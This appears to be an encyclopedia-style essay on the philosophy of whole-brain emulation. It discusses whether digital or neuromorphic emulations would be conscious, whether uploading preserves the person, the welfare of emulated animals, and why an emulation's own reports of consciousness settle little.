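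Anderson and Piccinini hold that at least some important parts of cognition are computational, but they argue that consciousness has aspects that are not. If so, a digital simulation of a brain will lack the brain's conscious aspects, however accurate it is. They add that if consciousness plays a part in cognition, some of cognition isn't entirely computational either.

A computer can simulate a non-computational process, as it does when it forecasts a storm. Suppose that pain has a non-computational aspect that makes people pull their hands away from hot stoves. A program could calculate when this would happen and move the emulated hand at the right moment, without any pain in the machine. So Anderson and Piccinini don't have to predict that an emulation would behave oddly.

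On their view, a neuromorphic chip could likewise perform all the computations of a brain and still lack whatever else consciousness needs. But it is hard to test whether a machine meets this further requirement without knowing what it is. A defender of emulation can fairly ask which physical properties are missing, and why they matter when the brain's colour and weight presumably don't.

The main views disagree about both kinds of machine. In the table, both emulations behave exactly as the original brain would:

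| View | Digital emulation | Analog neuromorphic emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational invariance | Has the same cognition and experience, because it keeps the brain's causal topology | Same verdict, for the same reason |
| Mechanistic account with sui generis neural vehicles | Only simulates neural computation, and lacks the conscious aspects of the brain | Could perform neural computation, but would be conscious only if it also had the right non-computational aspects |
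| Medium dependence | Leaves out properties of living tissue that matter to cognition, and perhaps to experience | Leaves out some of them too, though perhaps fewer |
| Integrated information theory | Intelligent but not conscious on an ordinary computer | Could be conscious if its physical circuits form the right irreducible whole |
| Searle | Understands and experiences nothing just by running the program | Could have a mind if its materials have the brain's causal powers, which only evidence could show |

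Only organizational invariance implies that both machines would have minds. On the other four views the hardware matters, but for different reasons. An engineer would change how the circuits connect to meet the requirements of integrated information theory, but would have to add chemistry to meet those of medium dependence. Some defenders of medium dependence would also reject the table's starting assumption, because they doubt that a machine without living tissue could behave exactly as a brain does.

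Under integrated information theory, how conscious a machine is also depends on how it is wired, so some digital machines might be more conscious than some analog ones.

### Would the person survive?

Even if an emulation is conscious, it may be a different person from the one emulated. A molecule-for-molecule twin would have experiences just like yours, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not save you. Chalmers concludes that functional organization does not determine personal identity, although he thinks it determines consciousness. His argument that an emulation would be conscious therefore does not show that uploading preserves the person uploaded.

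Chalmers offers an argument on each side. In the first, a harmless scan of Dave's brain produces an emulation, DigiDave, while the biological original, BioDave, carries on as before. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the brain during the scan would make him Dave.

In the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. He stays conscious throughout, and it doesn't seem right to say that he died in any particular month. If he can survive this over years, he can presumably survive it over hours or minutes. In the limiting case, the surgeons replace everything at once, and it is unclear why that would kill him if replacement over a few minutes would not.

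The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is unsound. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the first is to treat the harmless scan as *fission*, in which one person divides into two. Derek Parfit argued that in such cases neither resulting person is strictly identical to the original, but the original still has everything that matters in survival. The best reply to the second argument is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one by one, but a copy built from scratch is a new ship.

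Piccinini objects that the usual fission story, in which surgeons put half a brain into each of two bodies, is physiologically impossible. Programs avoid this problem, because anyone with the file could start DigiDave on two computers. By the next day, the two copies would have different memories. They can't both be identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other. If survival means strict identity, this supports Piccinini's claim that the third assumption is false. The argument is weaker against someone who agrees with Parfit that strict identity isn't what matters.

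Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt them from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and 31% that the person would die. Of those who think that a person's survival depends on psychological continuity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who think it depends on the living organism. The survey didn't cover uploading, where people can also doubt that the copy would be conscious.

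Wang thinks that uploading fails whether or not the upload is conscious. If it isn't, its continued existence is worthless to the original person, and if it is, its experiences belong to it and not to them. The second part of this argument doesn't depend on his theory of mortal computation, because Chalmers's twin raises the same problem. It also assumes without argument that Parfit is wrong. Parfit would say that the original person could reasonably care about the upload's future as they care about their own.

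Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading would preserve him, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. The method researchers are developing, which involves slicing and imaging the brain, is destructive.

These questions already matter to people considering brain preservation. In 2018 a company called Nectome proposed to pump preservatives into the arteries of terminally ill patients while they were still alive, which would kill them. If uploading can't preserve anyone, a patient who agreed would lose their last days or weeks for nothing. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes people a century from now who conclude that bad philosophy killed their grandparents by leading them to reject brain preservation and uploading. Those grandparents would have lost much more than a few weeks of life, but only if an emulation would be conscious and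 would preserve the person. Someone who has their brain preserved after death risks little more than money, so they could reasonably accept a much lower chance of success than a healthy person considering a destructive scan.

### Who could be harmed?

Researchers will probably emulate animals long before people. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, and report that clinicians hope to use emulations to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders. An emulation would be useful for testing a painkiller only if it responded to injury and to the drug as a real brain does. An emulation that accurate would probably feel pain on Chalmers's view, but not on Searle's.

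For most animals, we are unsure both whether the animal can suffer and whether a digital emulation of it would keep that capacity. Suppose there is a one in two chance that young zebrafish can suffer and, if they can, a one in five chance that an emulation can too. The chance that an emulated zebrafish can suffer is then one in ten. This may seem low enough to ignore in a single short experiment, but a laboratory can copy the program as often as it likes, and a million runs would carry a one in ten chance of causing suffering in every run.

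The hardware would matter to this decision. A laboratory that accepted integrated information theory would worry more about a crude analog chip with the right connections than about a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer, while one that accepted organizational invariance would worry more about whichever machine emulated the brain more accurately.

Chalmers thinks DigiDave, an emulation of Dave, would presumably have some rights, though not Dave's rights to his possessions and friends. If DigiDave is conscious, deleting him without a backup might be killing him even if he was never Dave. Pausing him seems less serious, since he could resume without noticing the gap, but it would still be wrong to pause him for fifty years while the people he loved grew old.

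### Why its own reports wouldn't settle the matter

An accurate emulation of a person would say it was conscious whether or not it was, so asking it would not settle the question. When a person says "I'm in pain", activity in their neurons makes their mouth move. The emulation reproduces the pattern of that activity, so it produces the same sentence. Searle, Chalmers and defenders of integrated information theory would all predict this.

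An emulation's report is evidence of consciousness only if a conscious emulation is more likely to make it than an unconscious one. If both are certain to make it, someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the emulation was conscious should still put the chance at 40% after the report.

Other people's reports of being conscious can still count as evidence even if an emulation's do not, because we have other reasons to think that people are conscious. They have the same kind of brain and the same evolutionary history as we do. An emulation shares the brain's organisation but not its material, and the dispute is about which of these matters for consciousness.

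An emulation's reports would still deserve more attention than those of some other systems. Zanichelli and colleagues compare an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If an interviewer asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the language model would probably make one up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The emulation's answers would come from the same kind of process as the original person's, which is a good reason to trust what it said about its childhood. The same reasoning extends to what it said about its experiences only if that process is enough for experience.

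Chalmers expects that people would soon stop doubting once their friends and relatives had replaced parts of their brains and still seemed normal. He may well be right about that, but the friends and relatives would seem just as normal if he were wrong about consciousness, so the change of opinion wouldn't be evidence for his view.

For similar reasons, building an emulation would test some theories better than others. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, suggests that the successes and failures of brain emulation could show whether it requires analog technology. If digital emulations kept failing to learn or speak while analog ones succeeded, that would be strong evidence that digital models omit something important to cognition. If both kinds succeeded, we would know that digital machines can reproduce the behaviour, but not whether either machine felt anything.

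Asking DigiDave whether he is Dave would be no more useful. He would remember Dave's wedding and would sincerely say that he was there, even if BioDave were sitting in the next room.
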